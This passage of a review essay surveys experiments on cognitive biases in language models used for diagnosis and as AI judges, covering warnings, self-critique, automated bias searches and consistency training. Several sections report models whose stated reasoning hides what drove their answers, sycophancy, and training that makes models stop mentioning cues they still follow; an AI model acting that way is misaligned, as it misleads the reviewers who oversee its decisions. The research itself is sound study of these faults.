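| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 37.3% | 39.8% | 33.0% |

Biased patients lowered accuracy by 7 to 39 points, and the models' errors tended to agree with what the patient believed. The share of errors that matched the patient's belief ranged from 47% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with the third expected if errors had fallen evenly on the three wrong options.

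The instruction to consider everything, which didn't mention bias, was the only one that helped all six models, by an average of 4 points. The warning to look for bias raised the average by 1 point but made two models worse, and separating the facts lowered the average by 2 points. *Considering the opposite* had a similar result with people, who benefited more from a procedure than from an appeal to be unbiased. The best instruction also resembles Croskerry's question "What else might this be?".

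Zuo and colleagues think the bias warning did poorly because a biased patient's account is full of real symptoms. The model has to decide which statements reflect the patient's belief and which are facts, and many are both. For example, a patient with a torn aorta who is convinced it's a kidney stone might talk mostly about the pain in one flank, but that pain is real.

However, a gain of 4 points is small compared with an average loss of 20. The researchers didn't try the three instructions with neutral patients, so the best one may simply have improved diagnosis in general. The simulated patients were also more stubborn than most real ones and used medical terms that few patients would know, so the losses are probably larger than in ordinary consultations.

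### Letting the model find the bias

In *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making* (2025), Lyu, Ren and colleagues had the model diagnose the bias before correcting it, so that nobody had to name it in advance. They based their method, self-adaptive cognitive debiasing, on the advice that Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede gave to doctors. It has three steps:

1. The model splits the prompt into sentences and decides whether each one contains a bias.
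2. If it finds any, it works out what kind of bias each could be.
3. It rewrites the prompt to remove the bias and goes back to the first step. Once it finds no more bias, it answers the question.

The researchers added three kinds of trigger to two-choice questions about finance, medical research and law. For the availability trigger, they stated that 70% of the questions had a particular answer, which was wrong for the question being asked. For the bandwagon trigger, they presented the wrong answer as the one most people chose. For the loss aversion trigger, they threatened severe punishment for choosing the right answer if it turned out to be wrong, and no punishment for choosing the other. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on the medical questions, with 100 questions in each column.

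| | Availability | Bandwagon | Loss aversion | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 62% | 63% | 4% | 0% |
| Warning about bias | 69% | 90% | 14% | 0% |
| Model rewrites the prompt once | 90% | 90% | 90% | 77% |
| Self-adaptive debiasing | 90% | 91% | 90% | 88% |

The warning worked well against the bandwagon effect, as it had with AwaRe, but it barely helped against the threat of punishment and did not help against all three triggers together. Rewriting the prompt worked much better. The full procedure did little better than a single rewrite unless the prompt contained several triggers. Its advantage was larger with weaker models. GPT-3.5 averaged 78% on the medical questions with the full procedure and 65% with a single rewrite.

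Lyu and colleagues then removed the steps one at a time, using GPT-3.5. Without the second step, in which the model identifies the kind of bias, average accuracy fell from 85% to 76% in finance, from 78% to 67% in medicine and from 85% to 64% in law. This is some of the most direct evidence that identifying the particular bias helps more than only suspecting one. But it comes from one old model, and the extra step also gives the model more text, which could account for part of the gain.

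Models could identify biases here, while Wang and Redelmeier's model rarely did, probably because the triggers were different. A threat of punishment in a question about medical research is irrelevant to the answer, and it stands out when the model examines one sentence at a time. A clinical case written to mislead a doctor has no such sentence.

Once the model has found the trigger, the rewrite removes it, whereas a warning would leave the model to resist it. This works well when the sentence is worthless, but if the sentence reports that three colleagues diagnosed a kidney stone after seeing the scan, deleting it removes evidence. Lyu and colleagues did not report accuracy on questions without triggers, so nobody knows how often the procedure deletes something useful. They do mention that GPT-3.5's limited ability to detect bias may have led to redundant changes.

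The method also takes longer than a warning, since each round involves three extra requests to the model. Most of the benefit came in the first round. For GPT-3.5 on the medical questions, the first round added 44 points and the later ones added 7.

### Why talk about bias can grow while the bias remains

A language model produces text that fits its prompt, so mentioning cognitive biases in the prompt makes words about bias more likely in the answer, whether or not the diagnosis changes. To change the diagnosis, the model has to connect the warning with the particular detail that is misleading it, and a generic warning does not help it do so. This would explain why Wang and Redelmeier saw a hundredfold increase in discussion of bias and a 6.9% fall in the bias itself.

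Huang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether it was in a biased state, using prompts that contained a trigger with or without a warning. The classifiers were right more than 99% of the time. But they did almost as well on the model's earliest layers, before it has processed much of the meaning, so Huang and colleagues concluded that the classifiers were detecting the words of the warning. A warning can therefore clearly change a model's internal activity without indicating that its judgment is less biased.

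The researchers tried to fix this by comparing prompts that encouraged a bias with prompts that discouraged it, so that both mentioned the bias. The classifiers' average accuracy was still 98%. For judgment biases, it averaged 99.8% across all 80 layers, so it was very high even in most of the early ones. By the researchers' own reasoning, these classifiers may again have detected wording, since one prompt called a habit reliable and the other called it unreliable.

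The order of events also matters, because discussing bias cannot change a diagnosis that the model has in effect already settled on. The discussion also may not describe what produced the answer. Huang and colleagues cite work by Turpin and others on models whose step-by-step explanations did not match their actual reasons.

In BiasMedQA, the models had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't discuss bias, yet the tailored warnings recovered two-thirds of GPT-4's loss in accuracy. The two experiments used different cases and measures, so their results can't be compared directly. Still, a warning can evidently improve a model's answers without any visible reflection, and one that prompts a lot of reflection may not improve them much.

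Having a model write out more reasoning is not a reliable remedy either. Lyu and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to think step by step about the medical questions. Its accuracy rose from 6% to 50%, the same as a coin toss, when all three triggers were present, but fell from 66% to 3% when the threat of punishment was the only trigger.

A model's remarks about bias may themselves be a hazard for a reviewer. Wang and Redelmeier caution clinicians about answers that seem thoughtful and deliberate. A physician who reads that the model has considered anchoring and still favours a kidney stone may feel less need to check the aorta. A test of a warning should therefore score only the model's decisions, not its remarks about bias.

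### Models that reason before answering

Every model in these experiments dates from 2024 or earlier. Most answered without the long private reasoning that newer models do first, and Huang and colleagues list such reasoning models as a subject for future work. The size of the effects, and perhaps their direction, could be quite different in 2026 models.

OpenAI's o1-mini, the only reasoning model in these experiments, was much harder to mislead. In Zuo and colleagues' consultations, when the models received no warning, a biased patient lowered o1-mini's accuracy from 87.2% to 85.1% and GPT-4o's by 8.5 points. If later reasoning models are at least as resistant, a warning will have less bias to correct, and any overcorrection it causes will account for more of its overall effect.

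Zuo and colleagues also had o1-mini make the final diagnosis after another model had talked to the patient. They report that this recovered about 90% to 140% of the accuracy that five of the six models had lost when patients were biased. The figure can exceed 100% because o1-mini was better at the questions in general, including with neutral patients. The remaining gap in accuracy between neutral and biased patients is a better measure of resistance to bias.

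| Model that talked to the patient | Gap when it also made the diagnosis (points) | Gap when o1-mini made the diagnosis (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.0 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.5 | 11.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.0 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 25.8 | 12.5 |

The gap shrank for five of the six models but was always larger than the 2.1 points o1-mini lost when it talked to the patient itself. Zuo and colleagues suggest that the first model's conversation carried the patient's bias into the transcript. With biased patients, o1-mini was right 85% of the time after its own consultation and 73% after reading GPT-4o's, so which model asked the questions seems to have mattered a good deal.

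## Experiments that warn AI judges of other models' output

An AI judge is a language model that grades other models' answers, usually by picking the better of two answers to a question or by scoring a single answer. Judges cost far less than human graders, so developers use their verdicts to compare models, to reward good answers during training and to check models for faults. But if a judge prefers long answers, for example, a model trained on its verdicts will learn to pad its answers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inside the Unfair Judge* that a judge's biases can pass unnoticed into the models it is meant to audit.

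*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) recommended adding phrases to a judge's prompt to guard against particular biases, such as an instruction to disregard who wrote an answer. In an early test, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, gave Llama 3.1 70B pairs of answers to maths problems in which the right answer was a bare number and the wrong one a worked solution. The model chose correctly in 56% of pairs, and in only 58% when its prompt told it to avoid specific biases. Newer models respond better, though not to every warning.

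### Warning the judge, or having it criticise itself

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI and Gemma 4 26B from Google as judges. Each model judged 500 cases for each of seven biases. Four of the test sets came from Yang and colleagues, and the sets for authority, confidence and formatting were new.

The researchers tried two countermeasures. One was a bias-specific warning in the prompt, before the judge chose. The warning about authority bias described the tendency to favour answers that cite academic sources, said that fake citations don't make an answer more correct, and told the judge not to penalise an answer for lacking them. The other was a self-critique. After choosing, the judge read its choice and a definition of the bias, reasoned step by step about whether the bias had affected the choice,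 and reconsidered.

The table averages the results over the three models.

| Bias | The trap | Score with the standard prompt | Change with prior warning (points) | Change with self-critique (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | The right answer is a bare number, the wrong one a worked solution | 88% | −0.1 | +6.9 |
| Position | The same two answers appear in both orders | 84% | +1.6 | +2.2 |
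| Bandwagon | A note says 90% of people prefer the worse answer | 91% | +2.5 | +4.1 |
| Sentiment | The right answer sounds gloomy, the wrong ones cheerful | 84% | +2.2 | +3.4 |
| Authority | The wrong answer cites invented research | 67% | +15.7 | +10.5 |
| Confidence | The wrong answer sounds certain, the right one hesitant | 95% | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Formatting | The wrong solution looks like a textbook, the right one is plain text | 95% | −0.6 | +2.4 |

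The score measures accuracy for every bias except position bias. For position bias, it measures consistency, which is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same answer regardless of the order in which the two answers appear. A judge that always picked the wrong answer would therefore get a perfect consistency score.

Self-critique improved 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias. The prior warning improved 13, left one unchanged and made seven slightly worse, so Yin and colleagues overstate its effect when they call its improvements consistent. About two-thirds of the warning's total gain was on authority bias.

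The standard prompt already gave the judge a generic warning to avoid any potential bias and be as objective as possible. The fourth column therefore shows roughly what a bias-specific warning adds to a generic one. No judge worked without a warning, so the experiment can't show whether the generic one had any effect. The comparison is also imperfect because the printed warnings about position and bandwagon bias told the judge to consider helpfulness and level of detail, while the standard prompt asked only about correctness.

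### How much the critique has to be told

Yin and colleagues then varied the information about bias in the self-critique prompt, using only Claude Opus 4.6. In one version, they asked the model whether "any systematic bias" had influenced its judgment. In another, they gave it definitions of all seven biases without saying which applied, as in a list warning. In the third, they named and defined the bias that applied.

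| Bias | No critique | "Any systematic bias" | All seven definitions | Exact bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 94.0% | 94.8% | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| Position (consistency) | 87.4% | 93.2% | 90.2% | 92.6% |
| Bandwagon | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| Sentiment | 86.4% | 90.2% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| Authority | 78.8% | 80.8% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Confidence | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Formatting | 97.6% | 97.4% | 97.4% | 98.4% |
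| **Average gain (points)** | – | **1.8** | **2.1** | **3.1** |

The paper concludes that a generic self-critique is nearly as effective as one that defines the exact bias. The averages don't really support this, since the generic critique achieved a little over half the gain of the exact definition. These averages include position bias, which is scored differently. On the other six biases, Claude made 244 errors in 3,000 cases with no critique. The generic critique reduced the total by 33 (an average gain of 1.1 points), the list by 60 (2.0 points) and the exact definition by 84 (2.8 points).

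The generic critique did as well as the exact one on position and sentiment, and these two biases accounted for over three-quarters of its gain. It helped little with verbosity, where Claude made 30 errors without a critique, 26 with the generic one and 7 with the exact one. The difference of 19 errors between the two critiques is unlikely to be noise, but smaller differences may well be, because Claude's score for position bias with the exact critique varied between 91.2% and 92.6% across the paper's experiments.

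The generic critique also gave Claude a second look at the case and a chance to reason step by step. Where it worked as well as the exact critique, these may account for the whole gain. They evidently weren't enough for verbosity bias, where the definition must have helped. This is possibly because showing one's working is normally a virtue, so a critic looking for bias in general may not treat a preference for a worked solution over a bare number as bias. A critic told to look for verbosity bias has a specific preference to check for, the preference for longer answers.

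The list did almost as well as the exact definition on verbosity bias and equally well on authority bias. This is encouraging for a developer who knows which biases are likely but not which one affects a particular case. On bandwagon bias, however, Claude made five more errors with the list than with no critique. The researchers didn't repeat the comparison on the other two models.

### A list or a generic warning before the judgment

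*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared two warnings placed in the judge's prompt. One listed four biases, with advice such as "Make up your own mind first before looking at what others think." The other, a generic warning, told the judge to reflect on its reasoning, check whether it was biased and adjust if so. The table shows average accuracy for five models, including two trained to reason at length before answering. The models judged pairs of answers with known human preferences and ten-option chemistry questions.

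| | No misleading cue | Misleading cue | Cue and list warning | Cue and generic warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon, preference pairs | 64% | 47% | 66% | 57% |
| Bandwagon, chemistry | 50% | 50% | 48% | 58% |
| Authority, preference pairs | 65% | 64% | 66% | 65% |
| Authority, chemistry | 55% | 39% | 53% | 55% |

The average gain was about 8 points with the list and 9 with the generic warning, so neither was clearly better. The list did best where models had followed the majority on questions of preference. The generic warning did better on chemistry, but part of that gain was not a reduction in bias. In the second row, the false majority hadn't lowered average accuracy, yet the generic warning still raised it by 8 points. Perhaps the warning made the models check their chemistry. Neither warning changed average accuracy by more than 4 points in the tests of position bias.

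These figures are also rather unstable. With no misleading cue, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 76% of the chemistry questions right in one experiment and 95% in another. An 8-point difference between two warnings could easily be due to which questions the models happened to get.

A generic warning might help partially because a judge's biases appear to overlap inside the model without being the same. Xu and colleagues calculated a direction in a judge's internal activity for each bias and shifted the activity along it. Using the direction for the wrong bias changed scores about half as much as using the right one, but about three to four times as much as using a random direction. This explanation is still tentative, because random directions were almost as effective as the calculated ones in Huang and colleagues' earlier experiment, which used different models and biases.

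### Before or after the judgment

The authority cases are the best evidence on timing. Claude got 106 of the 500 wrong with the standard prompt. Warning it beforehand corrected 62 of these errors, but the net gain was 59, so the warning must also have made about three correct judgments wrong. Self-critique afterwards corrected 28 errors and introduced none.

Yin and colleagues looked at why the critique missed so many. In one case, the question was what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism in *The Lancet* had confirmed. One answer hesitantly said there was no link between the vaccine and autism, and the other said Wakefield had documented one. Claude chose the second. In its critique, Claude noted that the research was fraudulent but decided that the judge had probably chosen the answer for its relevance, not its air of authority. It therefore reported no bias, so the wrong answer stood.

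The critique went wrong because it required deciding what had motivated an earlier choice, even though all the necessary knowledge was available. Experts who reviewed other doctors' diagnoses disagreed on the same kind of question. The warning given beforehand didn't require this decision, since it instructed the judge to give citations no weight.

When the researchers described the earlier choice as another model's, the results changed by less than one point for every bias, so Claude doesn't seem to have favored its own choice.

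This doesn't prove that a warning works better before a judgment than after it, because the two prompts gave different instructions, and the critique prompt also told the model to answer "no" in ambiguous cases. A fair test of timing would give the judge the same instruction to ignore citations either before or after its first choice. The prior warning's advantage also disappears on other biases. On the verbosity cases, Gemma's accuracy rose from 76% to 92% with self-critique and fell by one percentage point with the prior warning.

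Yin and colleagues suggest using prior warnings for biases that a developer can foresee from the task's format, and self-critique for biases that depend on the content. They give verbosity as an example of both. In their results, self-critique worked better for verbosity, but it needs two extra requests to the model for each case. They did not test the two countermeasures together.

### When the wrong answer always carries the cue

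In every set except position, the misleading cue always favours a wrong or worse answer, as in BiasMedQA. A judge could therefore get full marks on six of the seven biases by choosing the shorter, gloomier, less confident or less popular answer, without knowing any facts.

The tests can't distinguish a judge that ignores citations from one that distrusts them. Outside the experiment, a citation often makes an answer better. The prior warning raised Claude's accuracy on the authority cases by 11.8 points. Yin and colleagues never tested pairs in which a genuine citation supports the right answer, but suppose the warning lowered accuracy on those by a hypothetical 5 points. It would then help overall only if the wrong answer had the citation in more than about 30% of pairs. The three judgments that the warning made wrong are little evidence about this kind of overcorrection, because the wrong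 answer had the citation in those cases too.

Only the position set is balanced. The warning described a tendency to favour the first answer and suggested looking at the second again. Consistency rose for gpt-oss and Gemma but fell from 87.4% to 85.6% for Claude. The warning may have pushed Claude too far towards the second answer, but the fall is small enough to be noise.

Xu and colleagues' design could expose overcorrection because it tested the same answer with a favourable and an unfavourable version of each cue. For bandwagon bias, one note said that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful, and the other said that 87% had found it unhelpful. The unfavourable note lowered the average score Llama 3.1 8B gave by about 1.6 points out of 10, but the favourable note also lowered it, by about half a point. Since this judge already gave answers lower scores when they were described as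 popular, a warning against following the crowd could lower those scores further.

All seven judges that Xu and colleagues tested lowered scores more for unfavourable cues than they raised them for favourable ones. In the new test sets, the researchers made the wrong answer impressive and also made the right one casual, hesitant or plain, so judges may have erred mainly by marking down the right answer. Because the warnings addressed both this error and overrating the wrong answer, the results don't show which part of the wording helped.

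### Procedures that name no bias

A developer can also change how a judge works without mentioning bias. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested nine ways of running a judge, none involving further training, on five models. The table shows results for the main ones, averaged over the models. The ordinary pairs of answers come from MT-Bench, which includes human preferences. The adversarial pairs come from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially attractive.

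| Procedure | Agreement on ordinary pairs | Agreement on adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a verdict with reasons | 63.5% | 75.5% |
| Score five criteria, such as accuracy and clarity | 64.5% | 74.1% |
| Analyse step by step before the verdict | 65.7% | 80.1% |
| Judge in both orders, and call a tie if the verdicts differ | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Combine all three | 68.2% | 70.9% |

Step-by-step analysis was the safest choice, since it helped on average with both ordinary and adversarial pairs and never made a model noticeably worse. Combining the procedures worked best on ordinary pairs, where Claude Sonnet 4 gained 11.5 points, but it lowered average agreement on adversarial pairs.

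Judging in both orders is a standard defence against position bias. These judges had almost no position bias when the two answers were identical, so there was little to correct. On the adversarial pairs, one answer was always better, so every tie was an error, and the procedure discarded correct verdicts by turning them into ties.

The same experiments show why a bias-specific warning should match the judge's own bias. When one answer was a padded version of the other, Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models tended to prefer the longer one. GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. Warning all five against favouring longer answers would increase Claude's bias towards shorter ones.

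Formatting had the largest effect. Four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose. On a sample of these pairs, they chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human readers chose it 57% of the time on average. Yet formatting almost never fooled Claude Opus 4.6 in the experiments by Yin and colleagues, which used different models and different tasks. Formatting may decide between two similarly good answers without persuading a judge that wrong arithmetic is right. Step-by-step analysis reduced the preference in some judges but did not remove it, so Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before judging them. This removes the trigger for the bias, as the rewritten prompts do in Lyu and colleagues' method.

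### Training a judge or a separate critic

Yang and colleagues trained a separate model to detect bias in a judge's decisions. The detector reads the answers and the judge's choice and reasons about whether a bias affected that choice. The judge then receives this reasoning and reconsiders. With the detector, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the verbosity cases rose from 56% to 94%, far more than the 1.4 points it had gained from instructions to avoid bias.

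The detector's reasoning helped GPT-4o more than its verdict did. GPT-4o got 72% of these cases right by itself, 76% when told only whether the detector had found bias, and 91% when it read the full reasoning. The reasoning compares the two answers in detail, so it may have helped the model with the question itself as well as with the bias. A detector trained on verdicts alone learned the shortcut of treating the shorter answer as correct.

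Yin and colleagues tested the detector on their three new biases, which its training had not covered. It made the judges worse in five of the nine combinations of judge and bias, though it helped all three judges with authority bias. They take this as evidence that the detector doesn't transfer reliably to new biases. But unfamiliar biases can't be the only problem, because its worst results were on position bias, which it had been trained on. All three judges became less consistent when they used it, and Gemma's consistency fell from 84% to 60%.

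Training can also change the judge. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents JudgeBiasBench, a set of paired cases for twelve biases. Its main measure is the share of correct judgments that become wrong when a biasing cue appears. Among 18 judges, this share ranged from 10% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42% for Prometheus, a model trained specifically to judge. Length, position and attractive formatting were the most persistent sources of bias.

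The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, with and without examples of the biases.

| Training | Accuracy without the cue | Accuracy with the cue | Correct judgments that the cue overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% |
| Ordinary judging examples | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| Judging examples including biased ones | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |

Training on biased examples greatly reduced the number of judgments that the cue overturned. But the trained judge did 5 points better with the cue than without it, whereas an unbiased judge would do equally well either way. The trained judge had probably learned to treat the cue as a sign of a worse answer, because the cue nearly always worked against the better answer in both its training and the test. The main measure can't detect this, since it counts only correct judgments that become wrong. The biased examples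 also lowered the judge's results on four general tests by 0.7 to 3.7 points compared with ordinary training.

Zhou and colleagues did not test a judge with a warning in its prompt, so their results can't show whether training works better than warning. Training requires access to the model, which many developers who use commercial judges don't have. Both methods start from known biases, but *BiasScope* (2026) searches for unknown ones automatically. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts a judge's stated confidence in ways that can also reduce biases nobody has specified.

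## Why a list of named biases cannot be completed, and what can replace it

Someone has to choose a bias before a warning can name it, which Sumita and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their AwaRe reminder. Their review of earlier research covers 38 biases in language models. Any doctor would recognise some, such as anchoring and base-rate neglect, but few people writing a warning would think of others, such as answering a survey differently when the rating scale has an even number of points. The review also cites research in which models got maths questions wrong in ways that people don't, so a list drawn from a psychology textbook would be incomplete. New models may also have biases that earlier ones lacked.

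### How many biases are worth naming

A simple model with invented numbers shows why a longer list doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there are 100 biases, ranked from most to least common. Bias number *i* causes an error in a case with probability 0.1/*i*, so the first causes an error in one case in ten and the last in one case in a thousand. Naming a bias in a warning corrects 30% of the errors that bias causes. Each name also adds reading time and false alarms, a combined harm equal to losing 0.002 of a correction per case.

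Adding bias *i* to the list is worthwhile if 0.3 × 0.1/*i* is greater than 0.002, which is true for the first 14 biases. Adding the fifteenth makes no net difference.

In 100 cases, the biases cause about 52 errors. The list's 14 names cover 33 of these errors. Naming those 14 biases corrects 9.8 errors but carries a penalty of 2.8, for a net gain of 7.0. The other 37% of the errors come from biases that the list doesn't name. Naming all 100 biases would correct 15.6 errors but carry a penalty of 20, so it would be worse than giving no warning.

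The table shows how the best list changes with the penalty per name and the spread of errors across the biases. The total stays at 52 errors per 100 cases.

| Assumption | Names worth listing | Errors from unnamed biases | Net corrections per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14 | 37% | 7.0 |
| Half the cost per name | 29 | 24% | 9.0 |
| Twice the cost per name | 7 | 50% | 5.0 |
| Errors concentrated in a few biases (proportional to 1/*i*²) | 6 | 9% | 13.0 |
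| Errors more spread out (proportional to 1/√*i*) | 17 | 63% | 2.4 |
| All biases equally common | 0 | 100% | 0 |

A list of named biases works well if a few biases cause most of the errors. If many biases each cause a few errors, even the best list achieves little. Nobody knows which is true of doctors or AI models.

The model also assumes that the person writing the list knows the ranking. Someone who picked 14 of the 100 biases at random would correct about 2.2 errors per 100 cases, fewer than the 2.8 needed to break even. Case reviews are a poor source for the ranking because the experts in the study by Zwaan and colleagues agreed so little on which biases a case contained.

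The model makes two other simplifications, which have opposite effects. A fourteenth name may distract people from the first, which would make long lists worse than they are in the model. But biases overlap, so a warning about anchoring may also prevent some premature closure. The model also leaves out a possible harm of incomplete lists. In the experiment by Kämmer and colleagues, checklists without the right diagnosis still made students more confident, and a list of biases might do the same for a reviewer whose actual bias isn't on it.

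### Searching for biases automatically

*BiasScope* tries to find the missing names by having language models search for the biases of an AI judge. The search starts with a library of seven known biases and repeats these steps:

1. A larger model, called the teacher, takes pairs of answers in which one is better and rewrites the worse one to exploit a bias in the library.
2. The judge chooses an answer from each pair and explains its choice. The researchers keep the cases it gets wrong.
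3. The judge explains its mistaken reasoning further, which tends to bring out more mistakes.
4. The teacher reads these explanations, names biases that could account for them and merges any duplicates.
5. The teacher rewrites the worse answers in a separate test set, JudgeBench, to exploit each new bias in turn. If the judge makes more errors than it did on the original answers, the bias counts as validated and joins the library.

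In at most four rounds, the search validated between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models. These included a preference for new or unusual information and a preference for answers that match the source text word for word. Larger models in the same family had fewer biases, with 48 for the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 27 for the 7-billion model and 19 for the 14-billion model. The seven lists have 197 entries in total, though many probably overlap.

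The number of biases found depends on the amount of data and the teacher used in the search, as well as on the judge. When the researchers ran single rounds on a different dataset, they found more biases whenever they used more of it. Going from a quarter of the data to all of it raised the count from 12 to 27 for Mistral 7B and from 11 to 21 for Llama 3.1 8B. The search also found 29 biases in Llama with one teacher, 19 with another and 9 with a third. The number of new biases levelled off by the last round of the original search, but this does not show that the lists were nearly complete.

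The validation step is weak because a candidate bias passes if it raises the error rate at all. JudgeBench has about 620 pairs. If rewriting the answers changed a judge's verdict at random on a fifth of them, the judge's error rate would typically rise or fall by almost 2 percentage points, and nearly half of all candidates with no real effect would pass.

Chance can't explain most of the results, because the validated biases raised error rates by 6.9 points on average. But any rewrite by a capable teacher may make a wrong answer more persuasive, regardless of which bias it targets. A comparison with neutral rewrites would have measured this effect.

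The researchers checked whether longer answers explained the rise. On another test set, the rewritten answers raised Llama's error rate from 25% to 46%, but only to 28% after the researchers cut them to about the length of the originals. Cutting an answer short also damages it, so this comparison probably exaggerates the effect of length. Still, the result leaves much less evidence for dozens of separate biases.

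*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test. Seven models decided whom to interview for a job, whose loan to approve and whom to admit to university. For each task, a language model read 30 applications and suggested features that might affect the decision. For each feature, it then produced paired versions of up to 2,500 applications, one emphasising the feature and one without it. The researchers kept a feature only if it changed decisions more often in one direction than the other, by a margin that was significant after correction for the number of features tested, and if the models rarely gave it as a reason.

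The search found biases that earlier researchers had identified by hand, such as gender and race, and others that they had not, such as the formality of the writing. The biases differed between models. QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish by 4 percentage points and usually did not say so. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than for otherwise identical applicants, and cited religion in only 12% of the responses where the decision changed. A reviewer who read the model's reasoning would usually have missed this.

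"Bias" here means any systematic effect, so it can include legitimate preferences, such as preferring to interview Spanish speakers for some jobs. Even this search can find only features that a language model proposes after reading 30 applications. A third of the biases it flagged had 95% confidence intervals that included zero, which is odd for effects that had passed a corrected test.

### Changing the procedure or removing the cue

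Some forcing procedures work without anyone naming a bias to the judge. For instance, a developer can show the judge two answers in both orders and combine the verdicts. But someone had to know about position bias to design this procedure, and Sumita and colleagues point out that methods based on shuffling the options do not address other biases. The swap is therefore still an item on the list, in the form of an action. A developer who used a separate procedure for every bias would face the same limit as in the model above, probably with more work per item, since each swap requires another judgment.

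Hiding the AI's answer until the reviewer has entered their own is a broader safeguard, because it can protect against wrong advice whatever the cause of the error. It does not protect against misleading information in the case itself, such as in a triage note, because the reviewer reads the same note as the AI.

Removing a suspect cue requires someone to find it first. This is easy when the cue is one sentence about what most people prefer. But Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that the misleading information may be spread across the whole text. A patient's account might suggest anxiety through its tone and choice of detail, and deleting any single sentence wouldn't remove that suggestion. They add that researchers can't yet reliably remove such information from a model's internal activity either.

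### Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues

Consistency training aims to make a model give the same answer with and without an irrelevant cue. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) first had GPT-3.5 answer multiple-choice questions with step-by-step reasoning. They then added a suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is B", and trained the model to respond as it had without the suggestion, which did not require knowing the right answers. They chose the suggested option at random, so it was sometimes correct and the model had no reason to learn that suggestions are usually wrong.

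The researchers tested the model on new questions with nine biases, eight of which had been held out of training. A control model had the same amount of further training on its own answers, without any cues. For most biases, the table shows how many percentage points more often a model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and position, it shows how often the model changed its answer.

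| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| An example in the prompt has the wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| A black square marks the right answers in the examples, then a wrong one | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| An irrelevant fact draws attention to one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Past bets turned out as the odds predicted, but this one didn't | 34 | 33 | 25 |
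| The model has to explain a wrong answer it seems to have given | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| The prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| The two answers swap places | 51 | 48 | 49 |

The training reduced the held-out biases by 37% on average, compared with 12% for the control. This is the best evidence so far that a countermeasure can work against biases nobody named. When the researchers used only one wording of the suggestion instead of many paraphrases, the average reduction fell to 20%.

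Chua and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to ignore text that points to an option, which may explain the two failures. An argument for a wrong answer is harder to ignore because the model may copy its flawed steps. Position bias involves no such text, and because two answers always appear in some order, there is also no unbiased version of the prompt to learn from.

The test's cues always pointed to wrong answers, so its results can't rule out overcorrection. Random suggestions during training make overcorrection less likely.

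*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller models. It reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions. Training on answers from GPT-3.5 generally worked less well than training each model on its own answers, perhaps because the older model's answers were worse. However, the sycophancy tests used the same kind of cue as the training, so they are weak evidence about held-out biases. Irpan and colleagues also note that consistency training makes existing good behaviour more robust but doesn't teach new good behaviour. A model that misses a torn aorta in a plainly written case would therefore learn to miss it more consistently.

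Newer experiments show that training a model to resist one bias reduces other biases less reliably than the first results suggested. Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to resist arguments for a wrong answer, then tested them on five biases held out of training. The standard method reduced the average bias across these five in Llama but not in gpt-oss-20b, which became more likely to defend a wrong answer it had apparently given earlier.

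The standard method also made both models less likely to mention a cue in cases where they still followed it. This side effect is serious for reviewers, because a physician who isn't told that the AI relied on a colleague's opinion has no chance to question that opinion. It probably occurs because the method trains the models to copy the entire response to the clean prompt, which doesn't mention the cue.

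Imran and colleagues therefore trained only the choice of answer. Suppose a model picks a certain option in 40% of its responses when the user suggests it and in 5% otherwise. Each response to the prompt with the suggestion earns a reward of

−(*p* − *q*)(*T* − *p*),

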